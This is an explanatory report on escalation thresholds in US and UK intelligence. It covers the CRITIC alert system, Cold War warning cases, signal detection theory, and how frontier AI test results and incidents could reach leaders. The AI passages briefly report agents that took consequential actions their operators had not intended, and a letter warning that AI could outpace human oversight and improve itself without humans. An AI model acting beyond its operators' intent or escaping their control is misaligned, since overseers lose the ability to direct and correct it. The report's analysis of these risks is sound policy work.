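# How governments decide which AI developments to escalate to their leaders

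## What escalation means and why technology is hard to warn about

In security agencies, escalation means passing a report up to leaders who have the power to decide how to respond. Most reports never reach those leaders. Agencies produce far more in a day than a president or prime minister could read in a month, so officials at several levels choose which reports to pass up, to whom, and how fast.

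Suppose an analyst at a US intelligence agency learns one evening that an AI company's newest model, not yet on sale, has broken into a mock corporate network in the company's own tests, from start to finish without human help. She can put the finding in a routine report that specialists will read over the following weeks, write a note to the head of her agency, who may raise it the next morning, or have the agency's watch centre call the White House that night. If the call is made and the test turns out to have been sloppy, her office will be embarrassed and its next warning will be taken less seriously. But if she files only the routine report, and the test was sound and criminals have a similar model within two months, her decision will look negligent.

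The escalation threshold is the level of evidence or importance at which an official must pass a finding up. A false alarm is the escalation of a development that turns out not to have needed leaders' attention. A miss is a development that did need their attention but that nobody escalated in time. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, which also do harm.

On these definitions, a warning that leaders hear and ignore is not a miss. But *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024), a study for the US National Intelligence University, found that most writers on the subject count a warning as successful only if it persuades. Proctor repeats a retort attributed to Henry Kissinger: "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." The Pentagon's warning handbook requires only that a good warning enable a decision, including a decision to do nothing. This lower standard suits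 escalation better, because an analyst has some control over what leaders hear and very little over what they do.

### The chain from collection to decision

A finding normally passes through four steps on its way to leaders. CIA authors summarised by Proctor called this sequence a "fragile chain of warning" because the warning fails if any link breaks.

| Step | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
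| Collection | The 18 agencies of the Intelligence Community; for AI, also the Commerce Department's model-testing centre | The intelligence agencies and diplomatic service; for AI, also the AI Security Institute |
| Assessment | Agency analysts; the National Intelligence Council for joint judgements | The Joint Intelligence Organisation drafts, the Joint Intelligence Committee endorses |
| Alert | White House Situation Room, then the National Security Adviser | Joint Intelligence Organisation and National Security Secretariat, then the National Security Adviser |
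| Decision | The president, with the National Security Council | The prime minister, with the National Security Council and, for AI, a new Cabinet committee |

Very few people work at the alert step. In *Inside The White House Situation Room*, Donley, O'Leary and Montgomery, who all served on or alongside the National Security Council staff, describe the American version in the 1980s and 1990s. About 30 people in five watch teams covered the world around the clock and routinely sent nearly 1,000 messages to the council's staff. When urgent news came in, duty officers checked with other operations centres and then telephoned key officials. The National Security Adviser was responsible for telling the president.

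Donley and colleagues give the example of a foreign head of state dying in the middle of the night. If no American citizens are in danger and the president has nothing to do about it, a call at 5 a.m. is soon enough. The test is whether a leader has something to do before morning, so even very important news can fail it. The analyst's hacking model would probably fail it too. Donley and colleagues add that such thresholds rested on trust between the adviser, the council's executive secretary and the Situation Room's director, which grew only out of daily contact.

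The assessment step in the United States is working poorly. According to Banco and Landay (2026), in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, the CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council in 2025, and leaders received fewer reports that combined the agencies' views. Tensions eased after Tulsi Gabbard resigned as director of national intelligence in June 2026, and the CIA has since resumed co-writing some assessments. But O'Neill (2026), a former CIA official, argued in *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants* that the choice of Bill Pulte as acting director suggested an office no longer competing to advise the president. All this makes it harder for an analyst to get a second agency's opinion before she sends something up, and gives her more reason to raise the matter by phone.

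AI findings have their own route to the president, through the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the small Commerce Department division that tests advanced models. In October 2026 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) noted that the centre had no permanent leader at the time and had stopped publishing its research. Test results now have a shorter path to the president, but fewer people outside the White House can question them along the way.

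Britain's arrangement is more formal. The Joint Intelligence Organisation writes assessments from secret and open sources, and a committee of senior officials from across government, chaired by the organisation's head, reviews and endorses them. Its remit includes emerging technology. The National Security Secretariat and Joint Intelligence Organisation also list early warning of threats and opportunities among the organisation's duties.

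The AI warning that reached Prime Minister Andy Burnham in late November 2026 came in a letter from the directors of the AI Security Institute, the government's own testing body (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, a belief they called "highly uncertain". They added that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" (both quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). Burnham had the letter published and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes these steps but does not mention the Joint Intelligence Committee.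 The institute already had a link to Downing Street, because its vice-chair, Jade Leung, had also become security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). A direct letter is quick, but it can lack the objections from other departments that a committee exists to supply.

### Attacks have dates and enemies

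The letter is an example of strategic warning, which means notice of an important threat early enough to change policy. Notice of an imminent event is called tactical warning. Proctor traces both terms to the Cold War, when the threat was a Soviet attack by missile or bomber. Cynthia Grabo, who wrote the classic American handbook on the subject, defined strategic warning as a judgement that the enemy has decided, or probably has decided, to use force. John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, two later authorities, put the horizon of strategic warning at six months to two years.

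Warning analysts' methods fit that problem. An indicator is an observable sign, chosen in advance, that a feared development is under way. An army that means to invade has to move fuel and call up reservists, so analysts can list these signs beforehand and watch for them. They also treat a threat as a capability plus an intention. These methods assume an enemy who at some point decides to act.

A technology may have no such enemy, and the letter to Burnham names neither an adversary nor a date. Good indicators are also harder to find. Proctor reports broad agreement that they should be timely, observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique, and uniqueness is the hardest of these to achieve with AI. Rising scores on hacking tests would come before a wave of better defence as well as a wave of break-ins. British officials have used frontier AI to find and help fix more than a thousand potential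 weaknesses in government systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). When intentions are unclear, the traditional advice, which Proctor quotes from the scholar Michael Handel, is to plan against what the other side can do. Following it literally with general-purpose AI would put leaders on alert at almost every new release.

### When a technological surprise is strategic

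If date and enemy are no guide, an analyst needs some other way to tell which technical developments to escalate to leaders. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, is the fullest recent attempt to provide one. It defines a strategic technological surprise as a development relating to technology that significantly and unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain, and thereby requires a major response. The Soviet satellite Sputnik meets this definition. Americans had thought the Soviet Union too backward to reach orbit first, and within a year of the launch Washington had created the research agency that became DARPA. The paper's main AI case is the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025.

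Under Langan Riekhof and Lin's definition, the person surprised must be a decision maker responsible for policy in the area. Surprising engineers alone is not enough, and a development can count even if engineers saw it coming for years. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), written about US Army research, treats the loss as one of military advantage, for instance in how well a force survives. Langan Riekhof and Lin's definition is broader. It includes social and economic upheaval and drops the requirement of a hostile actor, since some technologies may matter more than whoever brings them about.

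The third condition is awkward because if a surprise is strategic only when it calls for a major response, leaders have a say in whether it was strategic. The paper acknowledges this and describes the classification as "a somewhat discretionary decision". If two presidents received the same report on the hacking model, one might order an emergency programme to secure the power grid while the other did nothing. It is unclear whether the model would then be strategic in both cases or only in the first.

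Whether leaders can be wrong about what is strategic depends on the verb used to describe a strategic surprise. Langan Riekhof and Lin's discussion refers to a surprise that "warrants" a major response, while the definition itself uses "require" and the Hoover Institution's summary uses "forces". A development can warrant a response that no leader makes, and the unheeded pandemic warnings before COVID-19 are a likely example. On that reading, leaders can misjudge what is strategic. If the test is whether they actually responded, they can hardly be wrong, and a danger they ignored is left out of the record. Leaders' discretion also means that an analyst has to guess how they will react. A sensible guess saves a president's time, but an office that makes such guesses often enough learns to send up only what the president already cares about.

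Langan Riekhof and Lin also sort surprises by when they occur in a technology's life. The earliest is the emergence of new science, which is rare and hard to recognise because a breakthrough can look much like an error when first announced. Cold fusion was an error, but prions, infectious proteins that many biologists doubted when the discovery came in 1982, were real and eventually changed the rules for food and blood safety. Sometimes people expect an invention but not its timing, as when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, at least five years ahead of American estimates.

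Other surprises come well after the invention. People may use a technology in ways its makers never intended, as soldiers in Ukraine do when they spot artillery targets and drop grenades with hobby quadcopters. A technology can also spread faster than norms can adapt, as Facebook did when it grew within a decade from a college network into a global source of news. Side effects can take a long time to appear, as they did with asbestos. The hardest surprises to forecast, in the authors' view, depend on several developments coming together. The internet, for example, reached ordinary citizens only once there were personal computers, smartphones and wireless networks.

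This list is discouraging for anyone drafting a threshold. A discovery or a first test has a date on which an official could alert leaders, but most of the others do not. A rule based on new inventions would have flagged the Soviet bomb but missed the quadcopter, which did not have to change to become a weapon.

### Why a company usually knows first

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model can write software, answer medical questions and look for security holes. Its makers do not know everything it can do when they finish training it, so they test it. A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, especially in dangerous fields such as hacking or biology. Testers give the model a set of tasks, often with tools and a simulated computer network, and record which ones it completes. Completing a task shows that the model can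 do it, but failing is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have succeeded with a better set-up.

Results of this kind change quickly. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, Britain's AI minister cited AI Security Institute tests in which the length of hacking and other cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan, 2026). Most recent models were well above that trend. Gentry and Gordon's horizon for strategic warning runs from six months to two years. Even at the five-month pace, the length more than doubles in six months and grows about 28-fold in two years. An assessment that took six months to clear every department would describe a model that newer ones had already surpassed.

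The company that trains a model can run these tests before anyone outside has access to it. In 1949 the American government had to detect a secret that a hostile state was guarding. With AI, papers, patents and product launches reveal much of the general direction, but the decisive result may be on a company's servers in the agency's own country. Governments see it early mostly because companies let them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report, lists the lack of statutory powers to access models as one of ten gaps in British protection. American testing relies on a voluntary framework that the White House finalised in August 2026 but had not published by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

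Incidents follow the same pattern. Narayan told Parliament of several cases over the summer of 2026 in which AI agents took consequential actions their operators had not intended. He said OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had reported them. On 28 November, two days before he appeared in front of the parliamentary committee, Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and pressed both on what they were seeing in their own research.

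## The first written criteria for alerting a president, 1949 to 1961

Until July 1958, American intelligence agencies had no common written rule for what must reach the president at once. The rule they adopted that month created a special class of message, the CRITIC, and a revised version is still in force. It was meant to speed up messages, after delays had left Washington hours behind events in Hungary and the Middle East. Forecasts, and how presidents interpreted them, were the main problem in three Soviet technology cases of the same period: the atomic test of 1949, the Sputnik satellite of 1957 and the "missile gap" that followed. Slow messages had little to do with those cases.

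### The Soviet atomic test

In July 1948 Rear Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of central intelligence, sent President Truman a forecast of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gave mid-1950 as the earliest date that was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable. The State Department, the Army, the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission concurred. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on 29 August 1949, just under four years before the most probable date Truman was given and about ten months before the earliest, though writers often put the error at five years.

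The forecast had become less accurate as analysts worked on it. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, found that the CIA's estimates office began in October 1946 with a range of 1950 to 1953. Over the next two years its analysts leaned towards the later end, and they reissued the mid-1953 date five days before the test. They were confident because prewar geological surveys showed little usable uranium on Soviet territory.

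American intelligence already had evidence against that view. In January 1947 it learned that a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure, in that quantity, had no use except in making uranium metal, and the shipments implied as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts noticed that this conflicted with the geological evidence, but they trusted the geological evidence. None of the roughly 80 estimates the office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

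News of the test itself came by another route. On 3 September 1949 an Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. According to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified papers, this was the 112th alert from the Air Force's detection system. The other 111, which later theorists would call noise, had been caused by natural events such as earthquakes.

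On 9 September, without waiting for proof of an atomic explosion, Hillenkoetter told Truman in the CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949) that radioactivity over the North Pacific was higher than at any time since American tests the year before. He gave four possible causes: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford, or waste or an accident at a Soviet bomb plant. He noted that a volcano north of Japan had erupted on 2 September. *How the U.S. Detected Russia's First Nuclear Test* (Lynch, 2019) recounts that Truman received confirmation only on 21 September and told the public two days later.

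This memo was the best escalation to a president in these three cases. It went up early, stated the doubt plainly, and set out the innocent explanations beside the alarming one. But it went to very few people. On 20 September, when the scientists were nearly certain, the CIA's own estimates office issued a paper repeating that mid-1953 was the most probable date. Burr attributes this to the office's distance from scientific intelligence, though the secrecy around the memo probably didn't help.

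Hillenkoetter defended the forecast before a congressional committee in October. "I don't think we were taken by surprise," he said, arguing that the error was only a few months. Because the forecast gave two dates, he could choose afterwards which one to be judged by, and he counted from the "remotely possible" date. The committee's chairman then read out the other date, and a senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate".

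### Sputnik

Eisenhower knew far more about Sputnik in advance than Truman had known about the bomb. In July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. The Soviet Union soon announced the same plan. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) uses the CIA's files to establish what the agency reported after that.

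| Date | What the CIA reported |
|---|---|
| December 1955 | Joint estimate of the agencies: a simple Soviet satellite possible by 1958 |
| January 1957 | Director Allen Dulles to the National Security Council: the Soviets could launch in early 1957 |
| March 1957 | Joint estimate: able to launch in 1957, and probably trying hard to be first |
| May 1957 | Dulles to Eisenhower: spy-plane evidence of activity at a second missile site, Tyuratam |
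| July 1957 | Dulles to the deputy defence secretary: evidence too thin to give a probability for any date |
| 30 September 1957 | Report from a Washington conference, leaving the impression that no launch was close |
| 4 October 1957 | Sputnik reaches orbit |

So the president had strategic warning but no tactical warning. Even the strategic warning was partly luck, because analysts had estimated when Soviet engineers would be able to orbit a satellite, not when they would, and the two happened to coincide. A 1958 CIA review acknowledged that "we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite."

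Officials also warned Eisenhower that coming second would hurt the United States. Richard Bissell of the CIA urged in 1954 that the country go first for the sake of prestige, and Nelson Rockefeller, then a presidential assistant, called it in 1955 "a race that we cannot afford to lose". Eisenhower disagreed. He wanted a scientific satellite kept separate from the military missile programme, and his administration chose a rocket that would be ready a full year later than the Army's. By this report's definitions, Sputnik was not a miss, because leaders had warning of the launch and its likely effect but misjudged the effect.

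Accounts of the Sputnik launch conflict. *Did Anyone Tell the President?*, a history by the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, says that the launch completely surprised the intelligence agencies and that Eisenhower learned of it 24 hours late. Ryan and Keeley were writing in the CIA's own journal, and the CIA has an interest in defending its record, but the dated estimates they cite show that the launch was not a complete surprise. The 24-hour delay is also wrong. According to NASA, a *New York Times* reporter at a Soviet embassy reception in Washington learned of the launch by telephone at about 6:15 that evening, and Eisenhower's press secretary told the president the same day.

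The files don't show that anyone made the warning hard to ignore. In Hatch's *DDE & NSA*, another agency history, Eisenhower's staff secretary describes giving him up to thirty or forty intelligence items a day, each about five lines long. A sentence on satellites had to compete with the rest for his attention. Herbert Scoville, who ran the CIA's scientific intelligence, told trainees in 1961 that on Sputnik "we guessed right, but still did not succeed". He blamed a shortage of hard facts, without which busy people had no reason to act.

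### The missile gap

Sputnik was launched on an intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, which could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In December 1957 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready for use between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960 they projected 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. In September 1961 a new joint estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the number at 10 to 25, which still proved somewhat high.

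The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) explains why the estimates of Soviet missile numbers were so wrong. The agencies knew from monitoring test flights that the missile worked, but they knew almost nothing about how many the Soviets were building or where they were putting them. Most Soviet territory was out of view, so the estimators reasoned that finding no launch sites did not mean there were none. That reasoning was fair, but it meant that hardly any finding could lower the estimate. In April 1960 a technical group concluded that Tyuratam was the only working launch site, and its chairman briefed Dulles, but the estimate was still much the same at the presidential election in November.

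Sherman Kent, the CIA's chief estimator, would have preferred to give no numbers for Soviet ICBMs. In a draft briefing note of February 1961, he called the evidence on deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" and wrote that the agencies could have waited for more if the weapon had been less important, but felt they had no choice. Escalating on weaker evidence is sensible when the stakes are higher, but sending up a number was a mistake because planners could compare it with the American total and see a gap. The agencies also disagreed on the number: for mid-1961, the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) record an earlier Army and Navy view of 50 missiles, a CIA figure of 150 and an Air Force figure of 200. British analysts came closer to the truth on ICBMs with much the same raw intelligence, so the error was not inevitable.

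The Soviet missile was real and deserved a president's attention. The alarm was wrong only about the number of missiles, but that error was expensive. According to *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's study for the CIA and the Kennedy Library, the Soviet missile test and Sputnik prompted Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Spy planes and the first reconnaissance satellites later showed that the missile gap had favoured the United States. The CIA's history maintains that the estimates contributed to the panic without causing it. That conclusion suits the CIA but is probably right, since the Soviet achievements of 1957 were public and the estimates were secret.

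### How a CRITIC travels

Eisenhower's reform aimed to reduce delay, which could at least be measured. In 1953 the most urgent intercepted messages took five or six hours at best to get through. When war broke out in the Middle East in October 1956, an alert from the NSA's director took seven hours to leave the building. A study of reporting on a 1957 crisis between Turkey and Syria found that reports took an average of nine and a half hours to reach Washington from the field. At a National Security Council meeting in March 1958, James Killian, the president's science adviser, spoke of delays of 50 hours or more. He regarded this mainly as a management problem, because someone had to decide what counted as most important, and keep trivia out, before anyone paid for a new network.

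A committee of the intelligence agencies defined critical information as information on a situation affecting American security or interests "to such an extent that it may require the immediate attention of the president". The committee wanted it delivered within ten minutes. Eisenhower accepted the proposal in August 1958, a month after American marines had landed in Lebanon at a day's notice and found the NSA too inflexible to help. The approved draft of the directive (National Security Council, 1958) put early warning of a Soviet attack first among the network's purposes. It assigned the Defense Department to run the network and the director of central intelligence to define what was critical.

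A CRITIC goes through these steps:

1. An official recognises that a piece of information fits the criteria. The ten minutes start here, so the time it takes to notice or to hesitate does not count.
2. The official marks the message CRITIC and sends it to the NSA by the fastest secure means. The marking overrides all other traffic. In the original network a device called a shunt box recognised a particular combination of letters and opened the circuit all the way to Washington, and nothing else could use that path until the message had passed.
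3. Equipment at NSA headquarters forwards the message automatically to every recipient at the same moment. The CIA's *Handling of Critical (CRITIC) Information* (1979) notes that only the NSA has the authority and the means to do this.
4. The recipients read it. In 1958 these were the main intelligence agencies and two Air Force commands, and intelligence headquarters had a chance to evaluate the item before it went on to the White House. The NSA's history now lists the president, military commands, the intelligence agencies and other officials with security duties.
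5. The sender follows up with corrections and details, and then closes or cancels the alert.

*Notes on the Critic System*, a declassified account by the intelligence officer Tidwell, describes the early results. In the first months the average time fell from nine and a half hours to about an hour and a half, and after a year to an hour or less. Times of ten minutes remained rare. Some reporters wrote far too much. One message ran to 3,000 code groups, which took at least half an hour to transmit on the equipment of the day. Another reporter addressed his CRITIC personally to General Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Staff woke him in the middle of the night, and the message could not go to its proper recipients until he released it.

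Tidwell also complained about people in Washington who expected every CRITIC to be "something of an earth-shaker". Many CRITICs were single signs of possible Soviet hostility that meant little alone. Only headquarters could see whether they formed a pattern, so reporters in the field had to send each one without knowing. The system was supposed to produce false alarms, and its users had to be taught not to resent them.

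### Directive 190 and an AI development

The current rule is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's Intelligence Community Directive 190, *Critical Information (CRITIC)*, signed in February 2015. Suppose the analyst from the previous section reads through it after learning that an American company's unreleased model broke into a mock corporate network without help.

| Wording | The analyst's case |
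|---|---|
| "possible threats to U.S. national security" | Met. A possible threat is enough. |
| So significant that they "require the immediate attention of the President" | Met if the president could usefully act that night, for instance by asking the company to delay release |
| "foreign governments, organizations, or individuals" | Not met on its face, since the company is American |
| "could imminently and materially jeopardize" | Material, probably. Imminent only if release or theft is close. |
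| Vital interests, among them critical infrastructure and cyberspace | Met |
| Unclassified information only where leaders are unlikely to have it | Met, since the company has not published the result |
| Doubt "should be resolved in favor of issuing a CRITIC" | Favours sending |

The foreign clause is the most awkward to apply. The directive's basic definition covers any sufficiently grave threat and mentions foreigners only in a further sentence beginning "Critical information includes". A determined reader could argue that "includes" leaves room for an American company. One of the directive's examples, an event that creates an immediate economic or humanitarian crisis, doesn't require a foreign culprit either. But the history supports a narrower reading. The CIA's 1979 guidance confined CRITICs to "foreign situations or developments", and the NSA's deputy director told Eisenhower that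 90 per cent of the warnings would come from intercepted communications. As officers would normally read it, the rule probably doesn't cover a test inside an American company, though it would cover a crippling attack carried out with the model. The same test result from a Chinese company would qualify much more easily, because training or releasing a model is an action of a foreign organisation.

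The instruction to resolve doubt in favour of sending helps the analyst if she is unsure whether the company's test was sound, because under the directive lack of confirmation is no reason to hold back. It is much less clear whether the instruction also determines which kinds of subject belong in the system.

The government's own model testers face a further obstacle. In 1979 any official of the United States government could start a CRITIC. The 2015 directive limits this to officials "in the IC" (the Intelligence Community), though Aftergood (2015), in *DNI Issues Directive on "Critical Information"*, found even that strikingly open. The government's model-testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which is not part of the Intelligence Community, so the officials most likely to see a dangerous test result first would have to persuade an intelligence officer to send it for them.

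Imminence raises a different difficulty, because a trend has no date. The cyber tasks that British testers measured were doubling in length every five months, or growing about 15 per cent a month. If last month's growth was no reason to wake the president, neither is the same growth this month. Strictly, though, the test of imminence applies to the harm, and a trend can bring harm close. For example, models might become able to break reliably into the control systems of power stations when criminals are weeks away from having such a model. A CRITIC would then be in order, but most of the chance to change policy would have gone.

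One provision gives trends some weight. An event that would not qualify alone may do so if it is closely linked to "some other matter of considerable significance". Rising test scores would therefore add weight to the theft of a model's files, or to a single odd break-in, though an officer would still need an event to report.

The directive's examples include attacks, outbreaks of war, assassinations, hostage-taking, upheavals and cyberattacks that disrupt essential services. Almost all are events that have already happened, and none is a new capability. Aftergood calls the threshold "fairly high", and the technology cases of 1949 to 1961 would have struggled to meet it. The Soviet test was the act of a foreign government, but by Burr's account Moscow had only a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951, so it is a stretch to say the test met the "imminently" requirement. It might have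 qualified only under the rule on doubt. Sputnik was in the newspapers. The missile estimates were projections, not based on any single event.

### The CRITIC of 11 September 2001

The most famous CRITIC went out at 9:49 a.m. on 11 September 2001, about an hour after the first hijacked plane struck the World Trade Center and minutes after another hit the Pentagon. The most detailed public reconstruction is *Chaos Theory*, a post on the oredigger61 blog by Miles Kara, who worked on the staffs of both official inquiries into the attacks. The North American Aerospace Defense Command wrote the two- or three-line message. The NSA relayed it three minutes later, at 9:52, and sent follow-ups at 10:14 and 10:48. The system therefore did very well on speed, the measure that had worried Eisenhower.

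Kara adds that the original message was inaccurate, as many CRITICs are, because they carry raw, unevaluated reports. The agencies could check little that morning. The NSA's notes of their conference call include a report that two fighters were intercepting another hijacked airliner, heading from New York to Washington, but no such plane existed. The NSA's history of the network, part of a series for the agency's fiftieth anniversary in 2002, nevertheless credits it with giving every president since Eisenhower timely warning of impending crises.

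The network could not have warned President Bush of the attacks, because nobody supplying it with information had recognised what was coming. But Ryan and Keeley point out that his daily intelligence brief had carried an article the month before, in August 2001, on al-Qaeda's intention to strike the United States directly. Like the Sputnik estimates, the article gave no date, and it reached him with his ordinary morning reading.

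## False alarms and missed warnings: the theory since 1962

The article on al-Qaeda that President Bush received in August 2001 was one item among many, and so were the clues to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. American codebreakers could read secret Japanese messages, and Washington could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, called the clues that pointed to the attack "signals" and the irrelevant or misleading material around them "noise". She argued that officials had plenty of signals but could not pick them out, a task that looks easy only afterwards, when everyone knows which clues mattered. She blamed neither negligent officers nor a presidential plot, the two causes Americans had argued over for years. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 cited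 her book, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*.

*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) lists the clues that preceded the attack on Pearl Harbor. In December 1940 the commandant of naval forces in Hawaii wrote to the Navy's leaders that Japan's first blow would probably be an air strike there. On 27 November 1941 the Navy warned its commanders of a "sudden aggressive move in any direction", though its analysts in Hawaii expected an attack on British Malaya. Three days later the Japanese changed their radio call signs. The fleet sailing towards Hawaii kept radio silence, and a Navy intelligence officer assumed that its carriers were still in Japanese waters. The Navy also knew that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes, but did not tell the Army. At 7:02 on the morning of the attack, an Army radar on Oahu picked up a group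 of approaching aircraft. The officer on duty told the operators to disregard them, assuming they were American bombers from the mainland.

Most of these clues had an innocent explanation at the time, but Copple thinks the commanders had ample warning and went on waiting for certainty. If so, their threshold for acting was too high. Wohlstetter argues that they could not tell a real threat from a harmless oddity, and that a lower threshold would have sent them to battle stations over every strange radio pattern. The difference matters because a commander can lower a threshold much faster than he can learn to tell threats from oddities, which takes years.

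### Betts on why lower thresholds disappoint

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable and even natural. According to E-International Relations' summary of his theory, they come mainly from politics and psychology, and much less from analysis and organisation. Reforms therefore tend to move the weakness somewhere else.

An office that has just missed something usually lowers its threshold for escalating developments. It catches more real dangers, but it also sends leaders more harmless developments, because the evidence for both looks alike. Leaders who hear many false alarms grow less attentive, so part of the gain disappears. Betts saw similar flaws in other popular remedies. Worst-case estimates lose credibility when the worst case repeatedly doesn't happen. A permanent devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against the prevailing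 view, easily becomes a ritual that leaders sit through. Leaders also lack the time to hear every dissenting view.

In a second article, from the winter of 1980–81, Betts examined sudden attacks that succeeded even though the victim had warning. Leaders hear the warning, doubt it and put off costly or provocative preparations. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 fits the pattern. Copple notes that American and British agencies warned their governments three months ahead, but France and Germany refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious. A former Defense Intelligence Agency officer, writing in The Cipher Brief, adds that governments imposed the most consequential sanctions and greatly increased lethal aid to Kyiv only after Russian troops had crossed the border. A lower threshold for warning leaders would not have helped, since they had already been warned.

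The main reply to Betts is that reducing misses must increase false alarms only if the quality of the evidence stays the same. In the case of the missile gap, better photographs lowered the estimate of Soviet missiles and also made analysts less likely to miss a real launch site. Betts's argument still holds in a narrower form, because errors never fall to zero and evidence takes time to improve. An office that wants fewer misses this month can lower its threshold for raising an alarm, but it probably can't get better satellites that quickly.

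### Sensitivity and the threshold

Betts's argument and the reply can both be expressed in signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for people such as radar operators. Suppose each development an analyst sees makes an impression of a certain strength. For unimportant developments, the strengths follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. For important developments, they follow a bell curve of the same shape with a higher mean. The distance between the two means is the analyst's sensitivity, written d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). The curves overlap, so some unimportant developments look alarming and some important ones look dull.

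The analyst chooses a point c on the scale and escalates everything above it. That point is the threshold. Two rates follow from it:

- The hit rate, H, is the share of important developments that she escalates: H = Φ(d′ − c).
- The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of unimportant developments that she escalates: F = Φ(−c).

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. Its inverse, z, turns a share back into a position on the scale, so d′ = z(H) − z(F). An outsider who knows the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F can therefore work out the analyst's sensitivity, d′, without knowing where she set her threshold.

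Lowering c from the top of the scale to the bottom raises the hit rate and the false-alarm rate together, from zero to 100 per cent. Plotting one against the other gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic. For an analyst with no sensitivity, the curve is a straight diagonal line, because each percentage point of hits she gains adds a percentage point of false alarms. As d′ grows, the curve bows towards the corner where she catches everything and raises no false alarms. Betts described movement along one curve, while his critics wanted to increase d′.

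American tornado warnings show changes in both the threshold for warning and forecasters' ability to predict tornadoes, because forecasters issue many warnings and soon learn whether each was right. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) examined 31 years of them. Forecasters warned of 26 per cent of tornadoes before they touched down in 1986 and 72 per cent in 2003, while the proportion of warnings that proved false slowly fell. A change of threshold alone could not have reduced both errors.

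In 2012 forecasters abruptly began issuing shorter warnings and apparently put more weight on avoiding false alarms, which became less common. But the share of tornadoes with advance warning dropped from 70 per cent in 2011 to about 50 per cent in 2013–16, and the average notice fell from almost 19 minutes to under 16. The tornadoes were about as strong and lasted about as long as before. Forecasters had mostly chosen a different balance of errors rather than become worse at their job, but this could not be seen from the detection figures alone.

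Weather services usually report a false-alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that prove false. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless situations that trigger a warning. The two measures differ widely when real dangers are rare.

### What a miss has to cost

Suppose a national security office reviews 1,000 technical developments a year, of which five truly need leaders' attention. The base rate is then half a per cent. The office is choosing between two thresholds, with figures invented for the purpose:

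| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Hits | 4 | 3 |
| Misses | 1 | 2 |
| False alarms | About 50 | About 10 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 7% | 23% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The two columns have nearly the same sensitivity, so they describe one office of fairly constant skill using two alert thresholds. At the low threshold, the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, but it applies to the 995 developments that don't matter, which produces 50 false alarms and only four hits. Even at the high threshold, 77 per cent of alerts are false, close to the roughly three-quarters of American tornado warnings that are false.

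Better analysts would reduce both false alarms and missed warnings. With a sensitivity of 3, the office could hold its false-alarm rate to 2 per cent and still catch 83 per cent of the developments that matter. It would have about 20 false alarms a year instead of 50, and slightly more hits than it now gets with the low threshold.

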